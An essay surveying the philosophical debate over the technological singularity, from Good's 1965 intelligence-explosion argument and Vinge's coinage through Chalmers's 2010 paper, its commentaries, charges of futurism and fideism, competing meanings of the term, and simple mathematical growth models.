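# Whether the Technological Singularity Is a Serious Philosophical Question

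## How the idea of a singularity reached academic philosophy

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines that can improve machines bring about intelligence far beyond the human level. Scholars disagree about whether it will happen and whether the question deserves their attention. Some think it raises a real problem about minds and values, while others consider it science fiction with predicted dates. For several decades, most academic philosophers ignored the subject.

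### Good's reasoning and the terms built on it

Most of the literature starts from three sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

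In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled in a step in this argument by explaining why a machine that is better than people at designing machines should be able to improve on itself. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But because it is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

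In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already predicted an "explosion" once people built a machine good enough to design a better one. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. He spent much of the 1965 paper on a theory of how the brain works, since he believed that designers would first have to understand more about the brain or about thought. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

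Several terms in the later debate come from this reasoning. An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which each generation of intelligent machines designs a more intelligent one, with large gains in a short time. *Recursive self-improvement* is a looser term for AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, whether or not the gains become explosive. A laboratory whose models write code for their successors already has some recursive self-improvement, and this could continue for decades without an explosion. *Superintelligence* means intelligence far above that of the most capable human.

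Chalmers added three labels that philosophers still use. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, which he suggested defining as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. People use the word *singularity* in several ways, but Chalmers took its core sense to be an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, one that ends in superintelligence. The *singularity hypothesis* is the claim that a singularity will happen.

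### From an obituary to the internet

The word "singularity" has a different origin from the reasoning behind the idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long memoir of his friend, a fellow mathematician and computing pioneer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster, as if history were heading for "some essential singularity" after which people could no longer live in the ways they were used to. He gave the matter one sentence and did not make clear which of them had come up with the phrase. Later writers made more of it. *Call for Papers*, issued in 2009 for a session at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP), described von Neumann as forecasting the singularity's arrival, which is a stronger claim than anything Ulam reported.

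Neither Ulam's sentence nor Good's paper started a scholarly discussion. Good was an eminent academic, but by Chalmers's account few people appreciated the article at the time. In the paper, Good called it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. The idea had already appeared in John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution", in which humans under attack from aliens design systems that design ever smarter systems, until these can win the war.

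Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond human understanding. He was complaining partly as a novelist, because he thought this meant that a writer who wants an intelligible story set more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between.

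Ten years later he made the case at length, at a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

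The discussion that followed took place mostly outside universities. Chalmers lists internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops organised by the independent Singularity Institute. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word to its widest audience with his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. Many of these writers predicted dates. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 web article, which he later marked obsolete. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by about 2030. Chalmers suspected that academics resisted the idea because of its "highly speculative flavor". This is a reasonable guess about their motives, and predictions that failed to come true on time probably added to the resistance.

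### Into the conference rooms

There were academic exceptions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a symposium on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and another at Stanford on 1 April 2000. The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the Stanford announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The announcement states, a little defensively, that recent books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "are not the works of crackpots", even if their scenarios are surrealistic and often shocking. Stanford's philosophy department was among the sponsors, but none of the eight invited speakers was a philosopher. They included computer scientists, a magazine editor and a radio astronomer. The symposium was also not much of a test of the idea. According to an attendee's report, Slashdot's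 *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, nobody on the panel seemed to doubt that intelligent machines would eventually be possible, and Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because of whom he had invited.

The next attempt came from the computer scientist Amnon Eden, who ran sessions on the singularity at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010. The first topic in Barcelona was how well the evidence supports the "Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil's thesis that progress speeds up. For Munich, Eden (2010) began with a more basic question, "What exactly is being claimed?", and then asked whether anyone could refute or corroborate the hypothesis, and how. Eden (2016) explained in *The Singularity Controversy* that by 2009 he and his colleagues still could not tell what the arguments under attack were. Published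 accounts disagreed about the causes of a singularity, its timing, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. The main conclusion of the sessions was that a proper debate on the merits had not yet taken place.

Chalmers started thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory at Indiana, and first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York led to his article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* the following year. He wanted to set out the argument from AI to AI+ to AI++ as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He also wanted philosophers and scientists to read it. He did not present the article's main themes as new.

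### The 26 commentaries

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, and at a party afterwards he and Uziel Awret agreed that the topic would suit a special journal issue. Awret, who became the guest editor, reported in *Introduction* (2012) that the invited and submitted commentaries filled two issues. He credited Chalmers with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea.

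*The Singularity*, Chalmers's 2012 reply to his commentators, sorts their 26 articles by attitude and is the closest thing to a survey of how scholars received the idea. The articles had 28 authors: nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers and eleven others, including an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychologist and two writers. Chalmers's counts for each attitude are approximate ("about four", "eleven or so"). Matching them against his list of the authors' fields shows where the philosophers stood.

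| Attitude to a singularity | Articles | Academic philosophers among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the claim that one is likely | 4 | 0 |
| Leans that way, or discusses it sympathetically | 11 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 2 |
| Firmly sceptical | 7 | 1 |
| Not placed | 1 | 1 |

Fifteen of the 26 articles in the symposium were favourable or at least sympathetic, but none of the four outright endorsements came from a philosopher. Three came from AI researchers (Marcus Hutter, Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber) and one from the physicist Frank Tipler. The typical philosopher in the symposium was sympathetic but not committed. The one article Chalmers did not classify, by Richard Brown, is mainly about consciousness.

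About twelve of the articles, fewer than half, dealt mainly with whether a singularity or human-level AI would happen at all. The rest discussed what a singularity would be like, how to handle one, and what it would mean for consciousness or personal identity. This matters when reading the table because a philosopher can find the scenario useful for thinking about personal identity without having a firm view on whether it will happen.

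Chalmers was less pleased with the sceptics. He judged that three of the seven firm sceptics engaged his argument in detail: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. He wrote that the other four (Igor Aleksander, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn) expressed their doubts "without really engaging these arguments". The three mild sceptics all engaged his argument at least a little.

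Chalmers was judging replies to his own paper, and Awret read some of them more generously. In Awret's summary, Greenfield argued against two premises in the case for human-level AI, Heylighen seemed to reject the same two, and Aleksander held that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. These are objections to identifiable steps, so three out of seven is probably the low end of a fair count. Even on that count, it would be odd to call the other four evasive, since Chalmers found enough in Aleksander, Greenfield and Heylighen to reply to them.

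Two contributors doubted that the topic deserved much discussion. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important, and Daniel Dennett said the same of society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others are more so. He thought that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, it would make sense for at least a hundred or so people to think hard about it.

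### Books, a mainstream journal and the classroom

Meanwhile Eden was turning his conference sessions into a book. The call for essays, from Eden, Søraker and Moor, asked for writing free of a "speculative and irrational line of argumentation". The resulting volume, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013), pairs essays with short rebuttals by known critics. Eden later wrote that every essay had one. The table of contents that the philosopher Eric Steinhart, one of the editors, put online under the title *The Singularity Hypothesis* lists at least one reply for seventeen of the nineteen essays after the overview, and four of those have two. The replies come from both believers and sceptics. Vinge and Kurzweil, for instance, both replied to Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

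*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the idea to a much larger readership. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, did not credit the book with deep originality, but said it brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas that emerged at the margins of academic thought". Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, two of the best-known moral philosophers of the time, considered the book important. By 2018–19, lecturers at the University of Notre Dame were explaining the intelligence explosion to students.

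In 2024, *Philosophical Studies*, an established journal of analytic philosophy, published David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which attacks the growth assumptions behind the argument. It may be better evidence that the singularity has been accepted as a philosophical topic than any of the sympathetic articles, since a philosopher thought the hypothesis worth refuting at length and a journal with no special interest in the subject published the paper. Jedlička (2025), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argued in *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe* that forecasters of an AI singularity often underestimate how far social forces could slow or even reverse technical progress.

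The idea gained a scholarly audience, but the publication record is poor evidence of whether it deserved one. Awret chose the topic partly because it suited a journal devoted to exploring controversies, and a topic can be controversial without having much substance. Scholars who thought the subject beneath notice also had little reason to submit a commentary, so the share of sympathetic articles probably overstates the sympathy in the profession. The earlier neglect is equally poor evidence against the idea, since Good's three sentences were as sound or unsound in 1965 as they were when 28 people wrote about them.

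As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of their research, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is recursive self-improvement in a loose sense, though no public system is yet far above the most capable humans in every field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already happening, while describing it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

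## What separates a philosophical question from popular futurism and from faith

The number of philosophers who have written about the singularity does not settle whether it is a philosophical question. Critics who deny that it is usually call it either popular futurism or a faith. Popular futurism here means writing for a general public that predicts the future, usually with dates and trend curves, and a faith means a belief that people hold without enough evidence. Each description fits some writing about the singularity, but judging whether either fits all of it requires some idea of what makes a question philosophical.

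### Marks of a philosophical question

Nobody in this literature has offered a formal test, but the reasons philosophers give for their interest point to three features.

One difference is that critics can reject the premises of a philosophical argument one at a time. Chalmers admitted that his discussion was speculative, but he thought people could reason about speculative outcomes with "at least a modicum of rigor". He numbered his premises so that critics who reject one can work out what else they would have to defend. For instance, someone who says there will never be human-level AI has to explain why nobody could ever build a working copy of the brain. Chalmers did not claim that his arguments were decisive.

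Chalmers's exchange with McDermott shows how this helps. McDermott objected that each machine might improve on the last by an exponentially smaller amount, so that intelligence would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already excluded this, because they require every step to be at least some fixed size. McDermott needed to attack the premise that steps of that size would keep coming. Chalmers's answer doesn't prove that premise, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether it is true.

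A philosophical question involves disputes about concepts that more data would not settle. Numbered premises alone do not make a question philosophical, since an engineer can set out the case for a new bridge in the same way. Chalmers listed several conceptual disputes that bear on the singularity. To know whether there could be an intelligence explosion, we need to understand what intelligence is and whether machines might have it. Whether an explosion would be good or bad depends on how intelligence relates to value. Whether people could play a significant part in the world afterwards may depend on whether a person would survive "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer.

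The dispute about value is much older than computers. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) points out that the argument from superintelligence to danger depends on the assumption that a very intelligent being need not be a good one. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have held that more rational beings would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. Bostrom holds that intelligence and morality are independent, and no benchmark score could settle this disagreement. Müller also counts something as a problem in AI ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is.

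The clearest difference between the philosophical question and futurism is that the philosophical question does not depend on a date. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and wrote that the precise values were not too important. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. His forecast may well turn out to have been too cautious, but that would not affect his argument.

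The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion, with such loose timing, was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which gives 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a mouse and a person. He thought cultural growth was more powerful but saw little reason to expect it to produce a gap of that size within centuries either. Saying "within centuries" therefore does rule out some possibilities, although far fewer than a date would.

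### Good's paragraph, Kurzweil's date and the plot of *Terminator*

Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine has all three features. A critic can deny that such a machine is possible, accept that it is possible but deny that it could design better ones, or accept both but deny that the improvements would be large or would continue. The last step is probably the best one to attack, because Good wrote "unquestionably" without arguing for it. The paragraph also relies on a disputed concept of intelligence as something that one system can have far more of than another. Good's guess that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century was wrong, but his reasoning is about what would happen after the first one is built, whenever that is.

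Kurzweil's date of 2045 is hard to classify because there is an argument behind it, which Eden and colleagues reconstruct as the "Argument from Acceleration". Its premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades, and that if it does, our achievements will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies. The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely. People have denied these premises. Modis, for example, rejects the second because he thinks technological progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration. But the date itself comes from a curve, and a better measurement could move it to 2035 or 2100 without changing anyone's mind about what intelligence or a person is.

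Fitting a curve to irrelevant data can also produce a reasonable-looking date. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the American writer Henry Adams proposed measuring technological progress by society's coal consumption. He calculated from his formulas that history would reach its critical point by about 2025, which Eden and colleagues call remarkably close to modern forecasts. Coal consumption in 1909 contained no information about software, so the match is probably a coincidence.

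Some AI researchers objected to the futurism because they wanted people to take their field seriously. In *Software Immortals*, a chapter in the same volume, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports a worry among researchers that exaggerated claims of success would harm AI. McDermott wished that Kurzweil "would stop writing these books!" Proudfoot adds that Gordon Moore's projections were about computer chips, and are no reason to think that doubling processing speed would double the speed of machine thought.

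The plot of *Terminator*, in which a hostile computer system called Skynet sends killer robots after people, has no premises, so nobody can refute it. A viewer can turn it into a claim, for example that superintelligent machines would come to hate us. But Eden reports that nearly all scientifically and philosophically informed accounts of the singularity reject that claim and describe the danger as indifference. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without intending to. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligence whose highest goal is making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories without any ill will towards the inhabitants.

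Fiction can still be useful to philosophers. Eden thinks some stories have contributed a lot to our understanding of AI's risks, and prefers the machines in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* to Skynet. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba is far more hostile to speculation about AI, but he too accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

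### Whether high stakes make a question philosophical

Chalmers gave two reasons for taking the singularity seriously. The first was that it raises the conceptual questions above. The second was practical. He thought an intelligence explosion might cure all known diseases and end poverty, or might end the human race, so even a small chance of one would make it worth thinking about. He later made the same point with numbers, in his remark about a 1% chance and a hundred people. He conceded that the hundred people's thinking might not improve the outcome, but pointed out that nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of thinking.

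Müller makes a related argument from doubt about one's own judgement. Someone who finds the case against a singularity compelling may still have a significant chance of being wrong. Because so much is at stake, Müller thinks that chance justifies discussion even among people who consider the event very unlikely.

The practical argument seems sound if one accepts the 1%. A hundred salaries are a tiny expense compared with the possible loss, so the conclusion would hold even if the probability were much lower. But the 1% needs support, and a person who thinks the true figure is one in a billion has no reason to accept it. The argument may remind some readers of Pascal's Wager, which says that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. It differs in important ways, because Chalmers asks people to think about the singularity rather than believe in it,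 and he does not rely on infinite stakes.

However, the argument does not show that the question is philosophical, because a question's practical importance does not determine whether it is philosophical. A 1% chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth this century would justify the work of far more than a hundred people, but they would be astronomers and engineers. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, though almost nothing depends on the answer.

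High stakes can still affect which philosophical questions deserve attention first. Whether a ship remains the same ship as its parts are gradually replaced is a philosophical puzzle. If a company offered to gradually replace your neurons, a similar puzzle would bear on a medical decision, because you would want to know whether you would survive.

The same distinction applies to the complaint that the topic is a distraction. When McDermott and Dennett said other dangers were more important, Chalmers answered that a hundred people thinking about the singularity would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This is a good answer to their version of the complaint, but a stronger version is that superintelligence has taken too much of the limited attention and money available. Grba accuses scholars of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival)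 of preferring AI dangers to calamities for which there is plenty of factual data, and notes that the technology sector has funded these scholars.

Grba may be right about the balance, and his version of the complaint is stronger now than it would have been when Chalmers was asking for a hundred people. But it is a reason to devote fewer resources to the question and has no bearing on what kind of question it is.

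### Complaints about the quality of the argument

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument at the City University of New York in 2009 and thought that talks like this gave philosophy a bad name. He complained that Chalmers extrapolated from the growth of computing power without understanding what causes intelligence. He also said that Chalmers left the levels of AI undefined and gave no positive reasons for his premises, leaving the audience to prove him wrong. Pigliucci was especially unimpressed by the phrase "absent defeaters", which Chalmers attached to every premise. He thought it reduced the argument to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something stops it.

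Chalmers answered most of this in a paper he published the following year, where he defined the levels and argued for each premise in turn. He wrote that hardware trends are "not a good guide", because the main obstacle to AI is software. He also limited defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He noted that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater.

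Pigliucci's complaint about defeaters still has some force because of how Chalmers treated shortages. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Chalmers allowed that a lack of resources might count as a defeater, or might mean that the capacity was never there. In his 2012 reply, he listed resource limitations among the defeaters. Suppose a critic thinks the world will run short of energy or chips long before anyone builds a superintelligence. On the 2012 wording, this critic could accept Chalmers's conclusion and still expect no singularity, which is close to what Pigliucci said.

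His other complaints concern definitions, the burden of proof and the risk of triviality. Philosophers routinely make such complaints about each other's work, and at most they show that Chalmers argued badly about a philosophical question.

Müller criticized the singularity narrative more calmly, writing that, despite some efforts, its assumptions "have not been investigated in detail". His main example is that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single scale on which any two agents can be compared, though neither discusses intelligence at any length in his book. Chalmers did state this assumption openly and said that people might question it. An unexamined assumption about the nature of intelligence gives philosophers something to investigate, and Müller himself thought the discussion justified. Thorstad has since examined the growth assumptions in a 2024 article.

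In a 2016 essay, the philosopher Luciano Floridi called believers in the singularity "Singularitarians" and deniers "AItheists", and dismissed both as rival faiths whose quarrel distracts from the problems of the AI we already have. He thought that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible. His protest is reasonable against people who are certain of the answer, but he still takes a position in the debate, since he denies Chalmers's first premise when he calls human-level AI utterly implausible. That judgement about likelihood was easier to defend in 2016 than it is now.

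### The charge of faith

The most careful version of the charge is *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic*, by Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, which appeared in the same volume as Proudfoot's chapter. It argues in six steps that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who believe something important despite having little or no evidence for it.

1. The singularity would be a weighty event, it involves beings that nobody has seen, and it is not close to us in time. The resurrection of Jesus has the same three properties. They do not say that the singularity is supernatural.
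2. People can believe in such an event on one of three bases. Rationalists have a logically valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. Empiricists have perceived the thing directly, and may reason from what they perceived. Fideists have neither.
3. The main serious argument for a singularity is Good's, as Chalmers restated it. It is valid, so everything depends on the premises.
4. The premises are not certain, evident or beyond reasonable doubt, partly because the human mind might do things that no ordinary computer can.
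5. The premises are not even probable.
6. Nobody has perceived a superintelligence either, so only fideism remains.

They were careful to add that a singularity might happen all the same.

The charge of fideism applies only to people who believe there will be a singularity. Suppose each of Chalmers's three steps has a 60% chance, given the one before. Then each is probable, but the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Someone who reasons like this does not believe there will be a singularity, but may still think a 22% chance is enough to worry about. Many people who take the question seriously are probably in this position. Bringsjord and his co-authors also set a limit of one century and left out the phrase "absent defeaters", so the belief they criticise is bolder than the one Chalmers defended.

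The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, and part of the evidence for that step is now out of date. In 2012 Bringsjord and colleagues observed that a sharp toddler could converse far better than any machine, and that no machine could turn a mathematical description of even an introductory-level function into a program that computes it. In a reply printed after the chapter, Vinge said that the programming task sounded doable with the computers of the day. AI systems now routinely hold conversations and write such programs. By the standard of the original argument, it would be hard to maintain that human-level AI is still less than probable. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded that this part "isn't much of an argument", but it matters that engineering could weaken it. If new evidence can make an unreasonable belief reasonable, then the original complaint was about the evidence available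 in 2012.

They also had a more philosophical reason for the fifth step. They had searched believers' writings for an account of how greater-than-human intelligence would differ from ours, apart from being faster, and found none. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a machine that equals a human mind but runs much faster, though he expected real superintelligence to involve more than this. The critics had already said that speed alone would not impress them. They would not call aliens ultraintelligent for playing perfect chess by running a known algorithm on very fast hardware. This objection still stands, but it is about what intelligence is.

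Proudfoot criticizes the predictions of Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and others that people will live on as software, possibly forever, which she calls "techno-supernaturalism." She compares these predictions with religious doctrine. For example, Bostrom has described a posthuman bliss that is beyond our imagination, and the twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides wrote that nobody on Earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come. Tipler expects future machines to resurrect the dead, partly from a sense of obligation, but Proudfoot asks why they should feel more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

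Her best evidence concerns Kurzweil's view of personal identity. He holds that a person is a pattern of information, which implies that a perfect copy of the pattern would be the same person. But he concedes that a copy made while he was alive would not be him, even if someone then destroyed the original. Proudfoot points out that this contradicts his theory, and that he keeps it anyway as his "personal philosophy". She compares this to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false, and the comparison seems fair.

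But almost all of this is about immortality. A reader could accept all of it, conclude that uploading is a form of death, and still think Good was right about machines designing better machines. Proudfoot evidently saw this, because she suggests that belief in the singularity may work as a therapy for the fear of death but adds in a footnote that this "does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis". Her objections to uploading are also philosophical, and concern whether a person can be identical to two copies at once and how much a pattern can change before the person is gone.

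Others prefer the word "myth". The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia put it in the title of a 2017 book that compares the singularity to the teachings of the ancient Gnostics, religious groups that hoped to escape the material world. Grba calls the singularity an "eschatological vision", a doctrine about the end of the world, and says it fuses religion with a love of technology.

Grba also makes objections unrelated to religion. He says that the idea depends on treating the mind as a computation that could run on any hardware, despite strong evidence that intelligence is a product of biological evolution. He also complains that Bostrom never explains how the first superintelligence would come about. Both objections challenge the claim that people will build machines of human-level intelligence or better, and defenders should answer them. Grba's further point, that software built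 to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, is less effective, because the paperclip machine could seek domination merely as a means to making paperclips.

### Why people believe a claim and whether it is true

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci traces the expectation of transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, which he thinks are pervasive in Western culture. The expectation then spread through popular magazines, engineering journals and even United States government reports. He notes that other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. Geraci and Robinson name some of the ancient texts, including the Book of Revelation, whose structure reappears in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil.

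This may well be correct, and it would explain why so many people like the idea, but it doesn't show whether the idea is true. A doctor can't judge from a hypochondriac's anxiety whether the patient is ill this time, and has to examine him. Defenders of the singularity make the same mistake of judging a belief by its motive when they dismiss sceptics as people who merely want humans to be special.

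If Geraci is right that many people in Western countries would believe in a coming transformation whatever the state of computer science, then the number of believers there and the enthusiasm of a bestselling author are both weak evidence that it will happen. But Chalmers's argument does not rely on how many people believe it.

Eden thought that by 2016 critics had gone beyond calling the concerns about AI mistaken and had begun to deny that there was a legitimate debate. An American think-tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and others dismissed the subject as a cult. Some critics refuted the plots of films and then attributed those plots to authors who had carefully rejected them. Eden headed a think-tank on the subject and had an interest in its reputation, but readers can check for themselves that Good's paragraph, unlike those films, contains no killer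 robots.

The charge of faith therefore applies to particular people, and it is fair to some of them. Someone who is certain that the singularity will come in 2045 and make them immortal probably believes this on faith. Someone else may think that the first ultraintelligent machine is likely but that later improvements would soon become small, and may be ready to change their mind if the improvements stayed large. Both are talking about the same hypothesis, but the objections from Bringsjord and Proudfoot apply only to the first person.

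## What "singularity" means, and whether it means anything definite

Some critics object to the word "singularity" itself. People use it in so many ways that two people can argue about whether a singularity will happen without actually disagreeing. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and reported that some critics already wanted to avoid the term. M. Chen (2023) went further in *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian* (*Philosophy & Technology*), arguing that we should give up the concept as well as the word.

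### Three schools and a common core

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the main meanings into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The *accelerating change* school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technological change leads to more change and therefore keeps accelerating. The *event horizon* school, which follows Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will produce a future stranger than most science fiction. The *intelligence explosion* school, which follows Good, holds that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop.

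Each school's claim has a bolder version. Some believers in accelerating change think progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when a technology will arrive. Some believers in an event horizon think nobody can predict anything about the world beyond it, which is a separate claim about the limits of knowledge. In the bold version of the intelligence explosion, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. At an average of 0.9, a hundred improvements would lead to 900 more before the process died out, while at 1.1 the process would keep growing until it hit a physical limit.

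Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest versions support each other while the bold ones conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who extends it to predict what computers will do in 2099, for example, is predicting beyond the event horizon and assuming that superhuman designers would improve chips no faster than human designers do.

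Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopted a moderate sense as the core one: Good's intelligence explosion, which may or may not involve infinity.

Eden found three components common to the careful accounts: acceleration (some quantity grows faster and faster), discontinuity (history reaches a turning point) and superintelligence (minds far beyond ours emerge). The turning point could last a few hours or several decades. A critic can accept some of these components and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but thinks that on a cosmic scale the next step would matter no more than earlier ones.

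Eden also distinguished a singularity produced by artificial intelligence from one produced by enhancing humans, which is called intelligence amplification. Writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as a victory over disease and ageing, so someone who dreads the singularity and someone who longs for it may have different events in mind.

The economist Robin Hanson counts the shifts to farming and industry as singularities, though neither needed a superintelligence, so his use of the word does not fit Eden's formula. According to Sandberg, Hanson found that estimates of world economic output over two million years fit three periods of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each shift made growth roughly a hundred times faster, and another shift of that size would mean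 doubling about every three weeks.

A version of the singularity hypothesis is definite enough to discuss if it names what grows, how fast, and what break in history follows.

| Sense | What grows | How fast | What break follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology, especially computing power per dollar | Exponentially | Technology transforms human life |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Intelligence, once it passes the human level | Much faster than before, with no figure | People can no longer foresee events |
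| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | The intelligence of successive machines | Large gains within years or decades | Superintelligence leaves people far behind |
| New growth mode (Hanson) | Economic output | About a hundred times faster than now | A new economic era, as with farming |

All four claims are vague in places, but they differ, and evidence against one may not affect another. Evidence that computing power per dollar had stopped improving would count heavily against Kurzweil's version, but Good's could still be true, because better machines might come from better software.

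### How growth can reach infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often by growing without limit. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because dividing 1 by ever smaller numbers gives ever larger results.

A *speed explosion* would produce a singularity in this sense. Chalmers traces the argument for one to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., approaches four years but never reaches it. After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast and the four-year limit is about a day and a half away. After twenty, they are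 about a million times as fast and the limit is about two minutes away.

A speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers does not count a faster mind as a more intelligent one, so running an average person's mind a million times faster would let that person get much more done without making them more intelligent. Conversely, each generation of machines might be far more intelligent than the last and still take ten years to design its successor.

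Other models use an equation for dA/dt, the rate at which an AI system's capability, A, grows. If dA/dt = A, doubling A doubles the growth rate, and A grows exponentially. If dA/dt = A², doubling A quadruples the growth rate, and A grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a definite time. Logistic growth starts like exponential growth but slows as it approaches a ceiling, which produces an S-shaped curve. In the table below, all three curves start at A = 1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, so its equation is dA/dt = A(1 − A/100).

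| Time | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.67 | no finite value |
| 5 | 148 | 60 | – |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6 | – |

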